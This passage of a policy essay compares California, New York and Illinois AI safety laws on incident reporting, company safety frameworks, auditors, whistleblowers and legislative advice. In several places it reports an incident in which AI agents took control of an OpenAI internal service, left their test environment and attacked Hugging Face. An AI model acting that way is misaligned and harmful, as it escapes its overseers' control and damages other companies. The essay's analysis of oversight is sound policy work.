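New York's and Illinois's wording is better in one respect, because the 72-hour clock can start when a developer learns facts that give it reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if its staff don't draw that conclusion. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the definition of an incident had included that, the 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

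Even a compulsory report would contain little. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition of an incident to include safety failures and unexpected dangerous abilities that have not yet harmed anyone, and let agencies adjust it as they learn. They would also give officials power to investigate. A company could limit the burden by sending a brief notice at once and the details after it had dealt with the problem.

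In response to such criticism, a spokesperson for California's emergency office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a stolen laptop but less convincing for a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company, since a developer could report that in a few paragraphs.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That cannot be checked, because the bill never took effect. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, so the public may learn more through ordinary legal powers than through the AI law.

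### How raters grade the published frameworks

SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, so the protection depends heavily on what the framework commits the developer to do. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

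The frameworks were weakest on the question that most concerns the public, which is how much risk a company will tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on defining that level of risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. At least one developer scored 0% on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. Most companies also scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers not yet identified.

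Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Such wording makes a framework hard to violate, and they note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. The law may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for skipping a specific test it promised to run, but probably not if it only promised to consider testing. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

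Some companies have weakened their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found some that had become less specific without a clear explanation. The Future of Life Institute, which rates nine companies twice a year, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED. The two groups used different methods, which makes the shared finding more believable, although both want stricter rules.

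These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from the precautions they take. SaferAI also scored the companies against a standard that its own researchers had proposed. Frameworks do sometimes change what a company does. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI itself chose the threshold, judged that the model had reached it and decided how long to pause.

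### Auditors and employees who can contradict the company

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially followed the law and its own framework, and on how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

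The Illinois bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. Gujarat had similar rules on paper when its auditors were reporting false pollution readings. Under the bill, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. The bill requires none of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest: random assignment, payment from a central fund and rechecks.

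Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its AI law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits and another that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The register could supply the names for assigning auditors at random.

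Better auditors would still check only whether a company did what it had promised, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year, much as a factory could pass an inspection if it wrote its own pollution limit. State officials would also receive the redacted report, so they would depend on the auditor for the parts the company had blacked out.

Employees may know things that auditors miss. California forbids developers to punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

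The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed this group. An engineer who works on a data centre and notices AI agents behaving strangely is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but SB 53 prohibits so little that a serious danger may not breach it.

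Illinois protects the same narrow group. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. None of the AI laws protects people who go straight to a newspaper, which is how the people of Cambridge heard about gene splicing.

### Where legislators get technical advice

Lawmakers can consult several public bodies about frontier models, but most answer to governments rather than legislatures. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department. Both employ specialists who test models, largely with the developers' cooperation. They can tell ministers what a model can do, but opposition legislators have no right to commission tests from them.

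The *International AI Safety Report* is public and separates what researchers agree on from what they dispute, without recommending particular policies. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members started work in 2026. The panel's reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they too will describe the evidence and leave governments to set the limits. This division of work matches Christiano's. A yearly report is slow for this subject, though, and neither group can make a company open its records.

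The Office of Technology Assessment began studying technical questions for committees of the US Congress in 1972. Its board had six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the House and Senate. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Congress barred most private employers from doing so in 1988. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off the office's funding, which was about $22 million a year. Congress has since relied on its research service, its audit office, witnesses and lobbyists, and the office's supporters have campaigned for its return.

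The polygraph case is encouraging, but it is only one case, and AI can change a lot in five years. California's experience also suggests that legislators lack more than advice. Its working group recommended outside assessments, and a committee understood the recommendation and wrote it into the bill, but the final law left it out. A better-informed legislature would still have had to win that argument against companies with more money and a governor who could veto the bill.

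### Objections to the laws and the replies

Critics commonly argue that disclosure rules are poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement with them. It questioned whether rules centred on disclosure adequately address catastrophic risk. Under such rules, a company that publishes an alarming assessment and releases the model anyway may still have complied fully.

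Defenders of California's approach argue that legislators do not yet know enough to set good limits. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes the state as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation without halting a useful technology. The history of gene splicing gives this argument some support, since the United States loosened its guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

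The reply works only if the evidence arrives, and the break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53. The state received no compulsory report, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Another weakness, Arnold and Llerena point out, is that a developer might have to report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out. If a law sets no minimum, a company can disclose less by assessing less. Requiring certain assessments would fix that without the need for agreement on a risk threshold.

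Critics suspect that the industry writes its own rules, and the weakening of SB 53 supports this. The largest companies can also benefit from strict laws if only they can afford to comply. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security.

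It's hard to know whether OpenAI had learned from the incident, wanted to repair its reputation or hoped to burden its competitors. The effect on small rivals would probably be modest, because most of the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The merits of the proposal don't depend on OpenAI's motive. It would make developers look for the kind of activity that OpenAI's own staff failed to understand in June, and a legislator can support it for that reason while refusing the company's other requests.

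The objection that AI advances faster than regulation is harder to answer. Illinois's first audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, kept growing at their recent pace, they would grow about thirtyfold in that time. A threshold of 10^26 operations could also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

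Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York gave its new office power to make detailed rules, which is quicker than passing another act. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature and governor would have to approve. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that failed in July.
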